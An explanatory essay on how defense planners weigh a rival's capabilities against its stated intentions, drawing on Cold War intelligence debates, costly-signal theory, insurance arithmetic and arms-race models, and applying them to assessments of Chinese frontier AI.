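# How defense establishments assess rival AI by capability and worst case

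## What it means to judge a rival by capabilities

Defense establishments, meaning the ministries, general staffs and intelligence agencies that prepare a country for war, maintain estimates of the powers they might have to fight. An estimate can start from what a rival can do or from what it wants to do. Since the years after the First World War, American military teaching has favored starting from what a rival can do. More recently, planners have begun to assess rivals' artificial intelligence as well as their ships, missiles and aircraft.

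Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. These models can write software, work through technical problems and carry out long tasks with little help. The frontier moves every few months, so a leading model can become ordinary within a year. Compute is the processing power that developers use to train and run such models. It comes from specialized chips, most of them in large data centers, and outsiders can count at least some of the chips and buildings.

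In November 2026, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House's Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party concluded that nobody could still assume a safe six-month Chinese lag in cybersecurity. They had examined the newest model from Zhipu, a Chinese developer. It is an open-weight model, so anyone can download its trained parameters and run them. An American developer had reported in September that the model could build complete cyber exploits (working attacks on software flaws) by itself, and that its skill was about level with that of Mythos Preview, an American model whose maker had judged it too dangerous for general release five months earlier. By the committees' own dates the lag was still about five months, so the dates do little to support their conclusion. The open weights support it more, because a user can remove the model's safeguards with a few thousand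 dollars' worth of compute.

China's stated intentions are different. Opening an AI conference in Shanghai on July 17, 2026, Xi Jinping called for openness, "win-win cooperation" and AI that always stays under human control, according to Xinhua's *Xi offers four observations on AI development, governance* (2026). The People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, promises more narrowly in its official newspaper that human commanders will keep the final decision. In *China's Military Says AI Can't Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That*, Lim (2026) found 45 articles in the newspaper asserting this in 2018 and 153 in 2025, a faster rise than in its AI coverage as a whole. Lim treats the count as evidence of institutional commitment but makes no claim about sincerity.

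A planner who starts from the Zhipu model's abilities assumes that exploits of this grade will reach American networks, whoever sends them, and spends money on faster patching and on sharing warnings. A planner who starts from Xi's speech puts the effort into talks on common rules and sees less reason to hurry. The evidence that might decide between these approaches is thin. A week before the speech, the Chinese military issued a notice seeking another Chinese model, DeepSeek, to support "intelligent attack" on a cyber training range. IANS's *China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills* (2026) noted that the committees identified no live operation in which the military had used it. A purchase notice is decent evidence that an army wants an ability, but much weaker evidence of how the army would use it or against whom.

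### A capability is something a rival can do

American officers in the 1950s used the word "capability" more strictly than in ordinary speech, where it means a quality or a stock of something, such as a fast chip or a large fleet. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, who head the US armed services, defined enemy capabilities in their dictionary as courses of action that the enemy is physically able to take and that would affect "the accomplishment of our mission". In January 1956, Abbot Smith applied the definition to civilian intelligence in *Notes on 'Capabilities' in National Intelligence*, published in an in-house journal of the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA). He replaced the commander's mission with the security interests of the United States.

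Under this definition, ten thousand advanced chips are not yet a capability. Using them to train, within a year, a model that can break into the software used to move American supplies would be one, provided the rival also had the engineers and the electricity. The definition also excludes any ability that doesn't affect one's own interests, however impressive it is.

Smith wrote that predicting what a nation will do takes knowledge and judgment but also "divination, and luck". Setting out what it can do still takes some luck, in his view, but an instructor can teach the job and a staff can refine its methods.

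### Gross and net capability

Smith then distinguished between gross and net capabilities. A gross capability is what a rival could do if nobody opposed it. One of his examples is, in substance, that the Chinese Communists could commit and support about 150,000 troops in Indochina. It leaves out whether the United States or anyone else could stop them. A net capability takes the opposition into account. American estimators described a net capability when they wrote that the Communists could take Quemoy, an island that the Chinese Nationalists held off the mainland coast, if they met only Nationalist forces. They described another when they judged that Israel's army of 49,000 could defeat any of its immediate neighbors.

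A rival's gross capability changes only when the rival itself changes, while its net capability also depends on changes in one's own side. If the United States and the Soviet Union both grew stronger in the same proportion, each side's gross capabilities would rise but its net capabilities would stay the same.

Careless wording can hide whether an estimate of capability accounts for opposition. Smith quoted an estimate that Soviet forces could manage "overrunning continental Europe" within a relatively short period. He could not tell whether it meant that the Soviet army could beat everything the West put in its way or only that it had enough men and trucks to spread across an undefended continent.

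The confusion had an institutional cause. Superiors warned intelligence officers not to "G-2 our own policy" (G-2 is the army's name for its intelligence staff). Commanders were responsible for judging how American forces would fare, and the intelligence agencies did not know American war plans. As a result, no national estimate stated how a Soviet invasion of Western Europe would probably go. Policymakers received the gross figure and, Smith complained, sometimes had to work out the net one themselves, "off the cuff". The Pentagon later set up an Office of Net Assessment to make such comparisons. Under this division of labor, a reader who mistakes a gross figure for a net one will overrate the rival even if nobody is pessimistic.

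Harold Kehm, in *Notes on Some Aspects of Intelligence Estimates*, disliked both terms. He replied to Smith that the Soviets could do almost anything if no one opposed them, so a capability considered apart from its circumstances has no practical meaning. Every real capability depends on a particular set of conditions and changes when they change. For example, the Soviet ability to stir up a war in Thailand depended on whether Burma and Thailand's allies backed the Thais. Kehm would accept the term "basic" capabilities for things a rival can do without interference, such as building a given number of bombs by 1959.

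Kehm's logic is stronger, but Smith's labels are still useful for reading estimates that don't state their conditions. The finding about Zhipu's model is a gross estimate because it concerns what the model can build. How much damage the exploits would do depends on how fast the people who run American networks find and fix the same vulnerabilities, perhaps with their own AI.

### Where the doctrine came from

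Kehm traced the rule that planners should work from capabilities to the American army's rejection of an older doctrine after the First World War. Under that doctrine, an intelligence officer first estimated the enemy's mission and then deduced what the enemy would do to fulfill it. Critics thought this method let too much "clairvoyance" into military decisions and all but required officers to imagine the enemy's most damaging move and gamble the whole plan on it.

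An instructor at the army's Command and General Staff School liked to argue for judging an enemy by capabilities rather than intentions with a story about Alexander von Kluck, who commanded a German army in 1914. In one day, Kluck changed his mind four times and issued three different orders, so opponents who knew exactly what he intended in the morning would have been wrong by evening.

Under the new capabilities doctrine, the intelligence officer listed what the enemy could do, and the commander then tested each of his own possible plans against every item on the list before choosing one. Kehm added that the intelligence officer should also judge, where evidence allowed, which of the enemy's options was more likely, but officers too often forgot this provision.

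The capabilities doctrine began partly as a protection against worst-case guessing, in which planners pick one bad possibility and base their plans on it. Under the doctrine, they were meant to list all the possibilities.

### How the most dangerous capability took over

By the 1950s, officers were mixing the two approaches in practice. Kehm quoted an officer, later a general, who taught his men to choose the plan with the best chance against "what they figure is the enemy's most dangerous capability". The officer used the language of the capabilities doctrine, but Kehm saw his advice as a return to the earlier doctrine, and even as a form of intentions-analysis, because a planner who follows it assumes that the enemy will use one particular capability.

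A small invented case shows why he was right. Suppose a rival could black out part of the power grid, steal the weights of a frontier model or scramble military logistics software. With no defenses the blackout would cost 100 units of damage and each of the others 60, so the blackout is the most dangerous. The defender can afford one of two plans, which would leave this much damage:

| What the rival does | Spend everything on the grid | Spread the money |
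|---|---|---|
| Attacks the grid | 30 | 45 |
| Steals model weights | 60 | 25 |
| Attacks logistics software | 60 | 25 |

The officer in Kehm's anecdote looks only at the top row and puts everything into the grid. That plan does worse than the other in two of the three rows, and its worst outcome is 60, compared with 45 for the other plan. If the rival will do exactly one of the three things, the grid plan gives lower average damage only when the chance of a grid attack is above 70 percent. Anyone who picks it to keep average damage down is therefore relying on a confident forecast of what the rival will do, even if he wouldn't call it a forecast.

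Colonel Sanford Kirtland made the opposite complaint in a 1954 thesis at the Air War College, arguing that estimators should openly take intentions into account. He granted that it is dangerous to base a plan on a shrewd guess that turns out wrong. But he argued that a country that plans on capabilities alone needs a preponderance of force, because it has to be ready for everything, and that it always makes conservative decisions. Kehm rejected the claim that the doctrine requires a preponderance of force. He wrote that a weaker side can use it too, just as a man in debt can use arithmetic, even though the result will be unwelcome. He largely conceded that the doctrine leads to conservative decisions, adding that leaders usually ought to be conservative in matters of life and death.

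Kirtland's other argument, that the line between capabilities and intentions is partly artificial, is harder to answer. An unsigned review of his thesis in the CIA journal agreed with him. Every estimator leaves out moves that would be absurd for the enemy, which already requires a judgment about what the enemy wants. Smith admitted this. Britain could conquer Iceland, and that would harm American interests, but no estimator bothered to list it. Some officers held that a commander must treat every enemy capability as certain to be used. Smith called that "somewhat academic" and doubted that any competent commander had ever done it. He advised rejecting many capabilities as improbable but none as impossible, since few people had foreseen that Tito would break with Stalin.

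The reviewer worried most about estimators who don't notice that a guess about intentions has already decided which facts about capabilities they include. They believe they are working from solid facts, and they claim the certainty such facts would justify. That seems the most lasting point in the exchange. Kehm's conclusion was close to Kirtland's. He proposed that every estimate include a separate paragraph on enemy intentions, with the supporting evidence. He thought current doctrine probably gave intentions too little weight, but that going to the opposite extreme would be worse.

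### Rumsfeld's capabilities-based planning

In 2001, half a century later, the Pentagon used nearly the same words for a different idea when Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld announced a "capabilities-based" approach to planning future forces. The reasoning was that the United States could not know which country or group would threaten it decades ahead, but it could anticipate the means an attacker might use. Planners should therefore think more about how an adversary might fight than about who it would be or where the war would happen.

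The officers of the 1920s assessed what a known enemy could do to them, whereas Rumsfeld's planners did not name an enemy. An essay in USNI News attacked the result as planning against a "nameless, faceless adversary" with no geography, allies or aims. It gave the example of the short-range stealth fighter, which made good sense in Europe in 1990 because there were many hardened airfields. Against China, the aircraft would have to fly from Okinawa, within reach of massed Chinese missiles. In Smith's terms, planners who name no opponent can list gross capabilities but cannot work out a net one.

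Rumsfeld's approach did address a real problem, though. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Threats or Capabilities?* (2009) recalled that nobody mentioned Iraq at Dick Cheney's 1989 Senate confirmation hearing for defense secretary, yet he was soon fighting a war against it. The forces for that war had to come from programs his predecessors had begun without knowing who the enemy would be. By 2009 Robert Gates, Rumsfeld's successor, had moved planning back toward specific adversaries. American assessments of Chinese AI follow this older approach, since they concern a named rival and a likely place of conflict, Taiwan.

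### The same rule on the other side

A rival's planners can judge by capabilities too, and this leads to the security dilemma, which the political scientist John Herz named in 1950. Even if neither state wants a war, one arms for its own safety, and its neighbor, which can see the arms but not the motive, arms in response. Both end up spending more, and neither is safer.

In the preface to *Military and Security Developments Involving the People's Republic of China 2025* (2025), the Department of War, as the Pentagon now calls itself, promises to make clear "our peaceful intentions". The report then assesses China largely by what the PLA is able to do, and lists military AI among the relevant technologies. It also describes Beijing's alarm at American missile deployments in the Philippines and arms sales to Taiwan, which Washington considers deterrence. A Chinese planner who also judged rivals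 by capabilities would disregard the American assurance and consider the missiles' range.

AI may make this harder because much of it serves both defense and attack. A model that finds software flaws for engineers to repair will also find them for an intruder, and a rival who learns only what the model can do cannot tell which use is intended.

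## Why planners discount a rival's stated intentions

A government whose AI could be used for either defense or attack can always say that it intends only to defend itself. Planners in other countries give such statements little weight, and they don't have to assume the government is lying to do so.

Sebastian Rosato, a political scientist at the University of Notre Dame, set out the reasons for discounting a rival's stated intentions in the Belfer Center's *Why the United States and China Are on a Collision Course* (2015). He defines intentions as a state's plans for threatening or using force over the medium to long term. Outsiders can't see these plans. Even in a democracy, only a handful of people know them, and they want secrecy, face little pressure to talk and can lie if asked.

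Leaders can also fake their intentions. A government planning an attack has a motive to look peaceful until it is ready, while a peaceful one may act fierce to deter attackers. That makes threats almost as hard to interpret as promises. In 1956 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev told Western diplomats, "We will bury you", but Stigler (2016), in *The Danger of False Peril*, suggested that he may really have been addressing his Politburo colleagues.

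Even if planners knew a rival's broader goals, they couldn't be sure how it would pursue them. A state that wants only security might seek it by leaving its neighbors alone or by eliminating them. Eyre Crowe of the British Foreign Office reasoned similarly about Germany in 1907.

### Policy can turn faster than forces can grow

Even a planner who judged a rival's intentions correctly would know only what the rival intends today. Those intentions change when new leaders take over and when existing leaders respond to shifts in alliances, technology or the balance of power.

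Suppose that a rival with a large missile force is friendly in 2027, but a new leader takes office in 2030 and the rival's policy is hostile by 2031. A defense against its missiles takes ten years to field. If the defender orders the system in 2027 despite the rival's friendly statements, it arrives in 2037, after six years of facing a hostile rival without it. Waiting until 2031 to order it would extend that period to ten years. The rival's statements in 2027 may have been honest. But even if the chance of a hostile turn is only 5 percent a year, the chance of at least one within ten years is about 40 percent.

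The example depends on the rival already having the missiles. If it had to build them from nothing, the defender could watch the factories and respond in time, so trusting the rival's friendly statements would do less harm. The argument for discounting intentions is therefore much stronger when the rival is already armed than when it only has the money to arm.

Planners who judge a rival by its capabilities rather than its stated intentions assume that capabilities change slowly, which is only partly true of AI. Data centers and power plants take years to build, but Zhipu's model reached roughly the level of an American frontier model within five months. Assuming that a rival's AI will stay as it is now may be as much a mistake as assuming that its leader will stay friendly.

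### What a costly signal can tell a planner

Rosato concludes that great powers cannot be confident that their peers are peaceful, which leaves them stuck in the security dilemma. He applies this to the United States and China, and considers competition between them virtually inevitable if China keeps rising.

The political scientists Charles Glaser and Andrew Kydd think a state can learn a good deal about a rival from costly signals, which are actions that use up resources a state can't recover or that limit what it can do later. A peaceful government is more willing to take such actions than a hostile one, so they are evidence of its intentions. CSET, a technology policy center at Georgetown University, has applied the idea to AI. It counts statements as well as actions, provided that backing down would hurt the sender's political standing, reputation or finances.

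Suppose a planner thinks a rival is equally likely to be peaceful or hostile. Either kind of government would promise peace, so a promise leaves the chance that it is hostile at 50 percent. If the rival pulls its army out of a neighboring country, and eight in ten peaceful governments would do that but only two in ten hostile ones, the chance falls to 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8), or 20 percent. Xi's call in Shanghai for AI under human control resembles the promise, because he gave up little by making it and could have made the same speech whatever he planned.

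Signals can alarm a rival as well as reassure it. Keren Yarhi-Milo's *In the Eye of the Beholder* (2013) quotes a passage in which Glaser wrote that a state's military buildup can convince an adversary that the state is "inherently more dangerous" than the adversary had believed. Glaser also argued that an arms control agreement can reassure, especially if it limits offensive weapons and allows effective verification.

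Rosato doubts that great powers send many signals of this kind. They rarely make deep arms cuts, which would leave them vulnerable and might look like weakness. Buying only defensive weapons also reveals little about their intentions, because states have been unable to agree on which weapons are defensive, as the World Disarmament Conference of 1932 showed. Past conduct is a guide only while a state's leader, goals, domestic politics and situation abroad all stay the same. He also dismisses membership of bodies such as the United Nations because, he says, they have not required members to renounce force explicitly. That is hard to reconcile with the UN Charter, which forbids the threat or use of force against other states, although the great powers can veto any penalty against themselves.

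Glaser, Kydd and colleagues (2015) answered Rosato in *Correspondence*, an exchange of letters in *International Security*. The two sides disagree partly because they set different standards. In the invented case, the planner has learned something important, but a one-in-five chance that the rival is hostile still leaves the planner far from confident. Rosato can be right that certainty is out of reach even if evidence can change the odds, as Glaser and Kydd argue.

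Even a credible signal of intent can become outdated, because intentions change. Withdrawing an army this year is evidence of the current leader's intentions, but a successor can send it back. A rising power may also cooperate because it is weak and stop when it no longer needs to. Destroying forces is a longer-lasting signal than moving them, since the next leader would have to rebuild them.

### Possibility against probability

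How a planner makes decisions determines whether a 20 percent chance of hostility should change a plan. In *Dueling Realisms* (1997), Stephen Brooks found that realists, scholars who see world politics as a competition among states with no authority above them, were divided on this question without having noticed it.

One branch of realism, the neorealism of Kenneth Waltz and John Mearsheimer, holds that states respond to the mere possibility of conflict. Its supporters argue that war can destroy a state, that nobody can be completely certain of another state's intentions, and that a state's own defenses are its only real protection. Brooks replied that a rational government could accept all three claims without assuming the worst, and could still take small risks when an attack was unlikely and defense was expensive. He thought neorealism rested on an unstated assumption that leaders are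 extremely fearful.

In the other branch, which Brooks called postclassical realism, states respond to the probability of conflict. That probability varies with geography, technology and economics. Conquest is less profitable, for instance, when a country's wealth comes from knowledge-intensive industries instead of mining and heavy industry.

Brooks suggested that neorealist states might be following a rule called minimax, under which one chooses whatever makes the worst possible outcome least bad. The alternative is to weigh each outcome by its probability. Suppose a defense program costs 4 units and would prevent a loss of 100 if the rival attacked:

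| Situation | Planner who weighs probabilities | Planner who minimizes the worst outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 6 percent chance of attack | Buys (expected loss 6, cost 4) | Buys |
| Trade lowers the chance to 2 percent | Doesn't buy (expected loss 2, cost 4) | Buys |
| 6 percent chance, but a weak economy doubles the program's cost | Doesn't buy (expected loss 6, cost 8) | Buys |

Economic conditions can change the first planner's decision by making an attack less likely or the program more of a burden. The second planner ignores probability, so trade could change the decision only by making an attack impossible, which it can't do. The burden wouldn't matter to this planner until the program cost as much as the attack itself. Brooks inferred from this that a state that fears every possible attack will put immediate readiness ahead of economic growth, even though growth pays for its future forces.

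He then compared the two branches with what states had recently done. Neorealists expected Germany and Japan to build up their forces to balance American power after the Cold War. Instead, German defense spending had fallen every year since 1990, and Japan's cabinet had approved cuts in 1995. Mearsheimer had also predicted in 1993 that Ukraine would keep the nuclear weapons it inherited from the Soviet Union. The United States pledged more than $900 million in aid if Ukraine gave them up, and Russia offered to forgive a multibillion-dollar energy debt. By June 1996, Ukraine had sent the last of about 1,900 warheads to Russia.

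These cases count against neorealism as a prediction of how states behave. They don't show that the states chose wisely, and defenders of worst-case planning can point to Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. The cases also reveal little about planners, because a general staff may well plan for a worst case that its cabinet then declines to fund.

Stigler, who taught at the US Naval War College, urged officers to weigh threats more themselves. He gave them questions to ask, such as whether a rival has troubles at home, whether it fears the United States, and whether there would still be time to respond later. One of his examples was the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, when President Kennedy put the chance of war at "between one in three and even". The Soviet arsenal then grew from 3,322 warheads to about 45,000 by 1986, and the United States lived with it. Stigler took this as strong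 evidence that Kennedy had exaggerated the danger. It is weaker evidence than he suggested, because a country can survive a serious risk through luck. He also admitted that he deliberately leaned toward skepticism to counter the many writers who lean toward alarm.

### How leaders and intelligence agencies read intentions

Yarhi-Milo examined how governments judged their adversaries in her 2013 article and her book *Knowing the Adversary* (2014). For the article, she reviewed more than 30,000 archival documents and intelligence reports and interviewed former officials. She studied Britain's view of Nazi Germany from 1934 to 1939, and American views of the Soviet Union during Jimmy Carter's presidency and Ronald Reagan's second term.

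She compared three explanations. Under the capabilities thesis, observers infer a rival's intentions from changes in its military strength. Under the behavior thesis, they infer them from other actions that involve risk or sacrifice, such as invading a country, withdrawing from one or signing a binding treaty. Under her own "selective attention" thesis, leaders rely on their existing theories and vivid experiences, especially face-to-face meetings, while intelligence agencies rely on what they know best, which is usually the rival's arsenal.

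In February 1978 Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser, gave the president a table that sorted Soviet behavior into benign, neutral and malignant. The table left out the Soviet military buildup, although including it would have helped his hawkish case. Cyrus Vance, the secretary of state, saw the same Soviet moves in Africa as opportunism. When Soviet troops invaded Afghanistan in December 1979, Carter decided that the Soviets were expansionist, but Vance did not change his mind. Carter also felt personally betrayed, because he had met Leonid Brezhnev six months earlier and come away believing they understood each other.

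The intelligence agencies disagreed with one another too, but they argued about Soviet strength. Those that thought Soviet forces stronger also expected more aggression.

The gap grew wider under Reagan. Mikhail Gorbachev accepted unequal cuts in intermediate-range missiles, began withdrawing from Afghanistan and proposed competitive elections. By mid-1988 these steps and four summit meetings had persuaded Reagan and his secretary of state, George Shultz, that Soviet aims had changed. Caspar Weinberger, who had been defense secretary until late 1987, never accepted that they had. National intelligence estimates kept describing Gorbachev's moves as tactical until mid-1989, and one issued five days after the Berlin Wall fell still treated the Warsaw Pact as hostile.

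Personal impressions can mislead badly. After meeting Hitler in September 1938, Neville Chamberlain wrote that he seemed "a man who could be relied upon when he had given his word". Britain's military chiefs paid more attention to German rearmament, but they also misjudged the timing of war. They concluded that Germany was unlikely to start a war before it was ready, and in April 1938 they estimated that it would not be ready before January 1942, but war began in September 1939.

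The chiefs' mistake shows that judging by capabilities doesn't always produce a worst case. The analysts whose estimates Yarhi-Milo read departed from the capabilities doctrine by using a rival's arsenal to judge what it wanted as well as what it could do. They sometimes reasoned in a circle, using assumptions about Soviet intentions to estimate future Soviet forces and then inferring intentions from those forces. The unsigned reviewer in the CIA journal had worried about much the same thing in the 1950s.

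Her evidence has several limits. Every case involves a Western democracy judging a non-democratic adversary, because comparable records from the other side were unavailable. The British chiefs rarely discussed political intentions, which were the Foreign Office's job, so she drew no definite conclusion about how they had judged Hitler's long-term aims. She relied on memoirs and interviews for Weinberger because his papers were still classified. She didn't try to determine who had judged the adversary correctly. Because the capabilities thesis and her own make the same prediction about intelligence agencies, the support for hers comes mainly from the contrast between those agencies and political leaders.

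Yarhi-Milo grants that costly actions did change minds, including Carter's, Reagan's and, after Hitler seized the rest of Czechoslovakia in March 1939, Chamberlain's. Her findings undermine the expectation that everyone will notice the same signals and interpret them the same way, but she says they don't refute the logic of costly signals.

In *Intentions in Great Power Politics* (2021), Rosato argues that the United States and the Soviet Union remained acutely uncertain about each other's intentions between 1985 and 1990 and kept competing for security. His argument fits the American intelligence estimates well but fits Reagan less well, since Reagan said in 1988 that the Cold War was over. Trust in Gorbachev varied across the U.S. government, and the agencies that prepared the estimates were the slowest to be reassured.

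### Russian military thinkers on the United States

CNA (2025), an American defense research organization, studied Russian military writing on threats and found a concentration on weapons similar to that in American and British records. Russian thinkers worry most about Prompt Global Strike, an American project to hit any target on earth with conventional weapons within an hour, and about American missile defense, now in the form of Golden Dome, a planned shield over the United States.

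Russian writers fit Golden Dome into a scenario that goes back to Soviet times, in which a war opens with a massive air and missile attack on Russia's leadership and nuclear forces. Three years of war in Ukraine had amplified fears of such an attack without changing the basic scenario. Many observers doubt that the United States can build Golden Dome as planned, but Russian writers have kept their existing assumptions about American missile defense, and many of them want more offensive weapons to overwhelm it.

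The same writers do judge intentions, however. They interpret Western military aid to Ukraine as part of a strategy to weaken Russia, and the supply of long-range weapons as a sign that the West is more willing to risk a direct clash. They treat weapons as evidence of purpose as well as strength, which resembles what Yarhi-Milo found in American estimates. But CNA was studying a military debate, which may differ from the advice that reaches the Kremlin.

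Western analysts of Russia face the same choice. The Atlantic Council (2024) used production data to put the greatest risk of a Russian attack on a NATO member in 2025–26, when it expected arms output, refurbishment and training to peak together. It added that Moscow would not decide on readiness alone, so understanding its political culture mattered as much as measuring its forces. Thomas Graham, in *Right-Sizing the Russian Threat*, started from the constraints on Moscow and judged an attack unlikely soon. He still wanted Europe to maintain its deterrent alongside diplomacy.

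## Why underestimating a rival is treated as costlier than overestimating

Graham's advice to maintain a deterrent against an unlikely attack makes sense if being caught unprepared would do far more harm than preparing for an attack that never comes.

During much of the Cold War, American analysts leaned toward the most plausible worst case because they considered it prudent, according to Raymond Garthoff's *Estimating Soviet Military Intentions and Capabilities*, a history of the CIA's work on the subject. An underestimate could bring "disaster and defeat", while an overestimate, they believed, would bring only "over insurance". Nobody asked directly whether American policy should prepare for the most likely threat or the most dangerous one. Garthoff thought policymakers should make that choice, but analysts sometimes made it for them by shading the estimate.

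Robert McNamara (1967) said in *Mutual Deterrence*, a speech he gave as defense secretary, that security depends on "assuming a worst plausible case" and being able to cope with it. He believed the Soviet Union was not trying to acquire the ability to destroy America's nuclear forces in a first strike, but he called the question in a sense irrelevant, since the United States would keep enough weapons to retaliate whatever the Soviets intended. By his figures, 400 warheads would destroy more than a third of the Soviet population and half of Soviet industry, and American forces had more than 2,200 on alert. Some of the surplus was needed because the force had to survive a surprise attack before it could retaliate.

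### The arithmetic of insurance

The insurance argument depends on asymmetric loss, a cost of error that differs by direction. Let Cu be the cost of each unit by which a planner underestimates the rival's force, and Co the cost of each unit by which he overestimates it. Suppose he has prepared for a force of size q and is thinking of preparing for one unit more. If the rival's force turns out to be larger than q, the extra unit saves him Cu. If it doesn't, he has wasted Co. He should keep adding units until the expected saving equals the expected waste. Writing F(q) for the probability that the rival's force is no larger than q, that happens when

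Cu × (1 − F(q)) = Co × F(q), which gives F(q) = Cu / (Cu + Co).

The best planning figure is therefore the Cu/(Cu + Co) quantile of the estimate. The rival's force has that probability of being at or below this level. If both kinds of error are equally harmful, this is the median.

Shops use the same rule to order stock. In a teaching example from MIT OpenCourseWare, a shop buys Christmas ornaments at $55, sells them at $80 and marks leftovers down to $40. The shop loses $25 of profit for each ornament it runs short and $15 for each one left over, so it should order enough to have about a 62.5 percent chance (25/40) of meeting demand. *Quantile forecast discrimination ability and value* (2015) derives the rule for anyone buying protection against an uncertain loss, and credits the underlying result to work from 1978 and 1997 by statisticians and economists.

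Suppose an underestimate costs nine times as much as an overestimate of the same size. Analysts put the rival's force at 100, with a standard deviation of 30, and their errors follow a bell curve, so there is about a two-thirds chance that the true figure lies between 70 and 130. The planner prepares for the 90 percent quantile, which is about 138. The expected cost of error is then about 53 Co, where Co is the cost of overestimating by one unit, compared with about 120 Co if he had prepared for 100. If better information cuts the standard deviation to 10, he prepares for about 113 and the expected cost falls to about 18 Co.

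This planner thinks the rival's force is probably around 100 and expects 138 to prove too high nine times in ten, so his high figure doesn't come from fear or bias. A run of overestimates is therefore poor evidence of bad judgment. Friedman (2025) cautions more generally, in *The World is More Uncertain Than You Think*, that a judgment can turn out wrong without having been unreasonable. The drop from 138 to 113 came entirely from information, since the rival had neither disarmed nor become friendlier, so a satellite photograph can save money even if it shows that the rival is as strong as analysts expected.

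The safety margin should be added only once. If analysts report 138 as their estimate, with a margin already included, and the planner adds another 38 for safety, the country prepares for about 177. Garthoff's complaint about analysts who shaded their estimates is partly about this double counting.

The formula also assumes that every unit of error does the same harm, which is often false with nuclear weapons. In an official comment on force plans from the Kennedy years, later published by the State Department, the writer asked how much destruction was enough and how certain it had to be. The writer thought the difference between killing 68 and 71 percent of the Soviet population clearly did not justify a larger force. At that level of destruction, underestimating the Soviets by a few missiles would have done the United States almost no harm.

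### When the rival reacts

A country's preparations can change what its rival builds. Garthoff's main objection to American analysts was that they treated Soviet forces and intentions as given and almost never recognized that these might be partly a response to American ones. He thought they missed this partly because they saw Soviet aims as mainly offensive. If the Soviets were partly responding to the United States, overestimating them could worsen the security dilemma.

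Lewis Fry Richardson, a Quaker physicist who served in an ambulance unit in the First World War, wrote the best-known equations for this process. The economist Ron Smith (2020), in *The Influence of the Richardson Arms Race Model*, sets them out as follows, with x and y as the two countries' levels of arms:

dx/dt = ky − ax + g

dy/dt = lx − by + h

Each country arms in response to the other (k and l), slows down as its own arms become a burden (a and b), and adds a constant amount because of long-standing grievances (g and h). Their arms levels stabilize if ab is greater than kl, meaning the burdens outweigh the reactions. Otherwise they grow without limit.

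A simpler version can test the insurance argument. Suppose each side wants a base force g plus 0.7 times the force it believes the other has. If both estimate accurately, each side's force x settles where x = g + 0.7x, at about 3.3g. If both add the 38 percent margin from the example above, each wants g + 0.7 × 1.384x, and the forces settle at about 32g. With the 13 percent margin from the case with better information, they settle at about 4.8g.

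The table adds a weaker reaction, in which each side wants a force only 0.3 times as large as the one it believes the other has, and a larger margin for planners who think an underestimate is 99 times as bad as an overestimate. It assumes that uncertainty stays proportional to the size of the force.

| Margin that both sides add | Each reacts to 0.3 of the other's force | Each reacts to 0.7 of the other's force |
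|---|---|---|
| None | 1.4g | 3.3g |
| 13 percent (9:1 costs, good information) | 1.5g | 4.8g |
| 38 percent (9:1 costs, poor information) | 1.7g | 32g |
| 70 percent (99:1 costs, poor information) | 2.0g | No limit |

At 32g, each side has a force nearly ten times as large as at 3.3g, but the balance between them is the same. The growth is also slow, so planners can misread it. Starting from 3.3g, each force reaches only about 11g after ten rounds of reaction, and in every round each planner sees the rival growing and has reason to think the high estimates were right. If only one side adds the 38 percent margin, its force settles at about 6.1g and the other's at about 5.3g, so most of the growth comes from both sides adding the margin at once. The bottom row is a problem for the insurance argument. Planners who fear a catastrophic defeat have the best reason to add a large margin, but when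 two of them face each other and react strongly, their forces never settle at a stable level.

All of this depends on how strongly real rivals react to each other, and the evidence is weak. Richardson called his equations a description of "what people would do if they did not stop to think", and Ron Smith reports that most surveys find only limited evidence of stable equations like them in data on military spending. India and Pakistan seemed to fit better from 1962 to 1997, but the pattern broke down around the time both became nuclear powers. Rising spending on both sides doesn't prove that they are reacting to each other either, because each country may be responding to its own arms industry or to a third power. Some scholars think domestic pressures explain most weapons programs.

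If reactions are weak, as in the left-hand column, Garthoff's objection does little to weaken the case for cautious planning, since the planner's force grows from 1.4g to 1.7g. If they are strong, the objection nearly defeats that case. *Stability analysis of Richardson models with delay for confrontation between two countries* (2026) gives each country a reaction time and shows that a stable balance can also break down once the delay passes a threshold.

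McNamara's own precautions illustrate what a rival might react to. *Draft Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Johnson* lists programs that the administration had begun in case the Soviet threat grew faster than expected. One worry was that the Soviets would put several independently aimed warheads on each of their large missiles, and one of the precautions was the Minuteman III, an American missile with three such warheads. A Soviet planner who judged by capabilities would have seen the United States building what McNamara feared the Soviets might build. According to Time's *Defense*, McNamara warned in his 1967 speech of a "mad momentum" in the development of new weapons.

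### The price in money and alarm

Even if the rival never reacts, insurance can cost too much. In the 1990s, the Pentagon kept enough forces to fight two major regional wars at nearly the same time. Conetta and Knight (1998), in *Dueling with Uncertainty*, put the price of the second-war capability at perhaps $50 billion a year, or $3 trillion over 60 years, for a situation that might arise only once. They thought such a price worth paying if a slow response to the second war meant catastrophe for the nation, and that the United States had been right to pay it on those grounds during the Cold War. They did not think a war in Korea or the Persian Gulf met that test. However, their calculation gives little weight to the possibility that being able to fight a second war helps deter one.

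Conetta and Knight also criticized the Pentagon's 1997 defense review for using "wild card" scenarios. The review said that each was improbable but that at least one was more likely than not to occur. That can be true. Ten independent scenarios with a 7 percent chance each, for example, give a 52 percent chance of at least one. But a planner who wants to be ready for whichever one occurs has to pay to prepare for all ten, and each preparation still has only a 7 percent chance of being used. Conetta and Knight thought such scenarios were useful for identifying warning signs but dangerous as a basis for deciding how large a force to buy.

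Overestimating a rival can also alarm it. In December 1980, the heads of American military intelligence judged that Soviet leaders were confident the balance had shifted in their favor and would become more aggressive. Garthoff writes that Soviet leaders believed no such thing. In 1981, Soviet intelligence began an unparalleled alert for a surprise nuclear attack by the United States and NATO, which lasted for much of the decade and peaked in late 1983. Garthoff doesn't show that American overestimates caused the alert, and American policy had become more confrontational for other reasons too. But a frightened nuclear power is more likely to attack by mistake, so an overestimate meant as insurance can make war more likely.

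### The Iraq estimate

The third cost is a war fought over a threat that doesn't exist, and the clearest case is the American estimate of Iraq's weapons. It began with an underestimate in November 1990, when American analysts judged that Iraq probably wouldn't have a nuclear weapon until the late 1990s. After the Gulf War of 1991, they learned that Iraq had been much closer to having one than almost anyone had expected. The WMD Commission's *Case Study*, part of an official inquiry for President George W. Bush, describes this as a humbling discovery that influenced their assessments for years.

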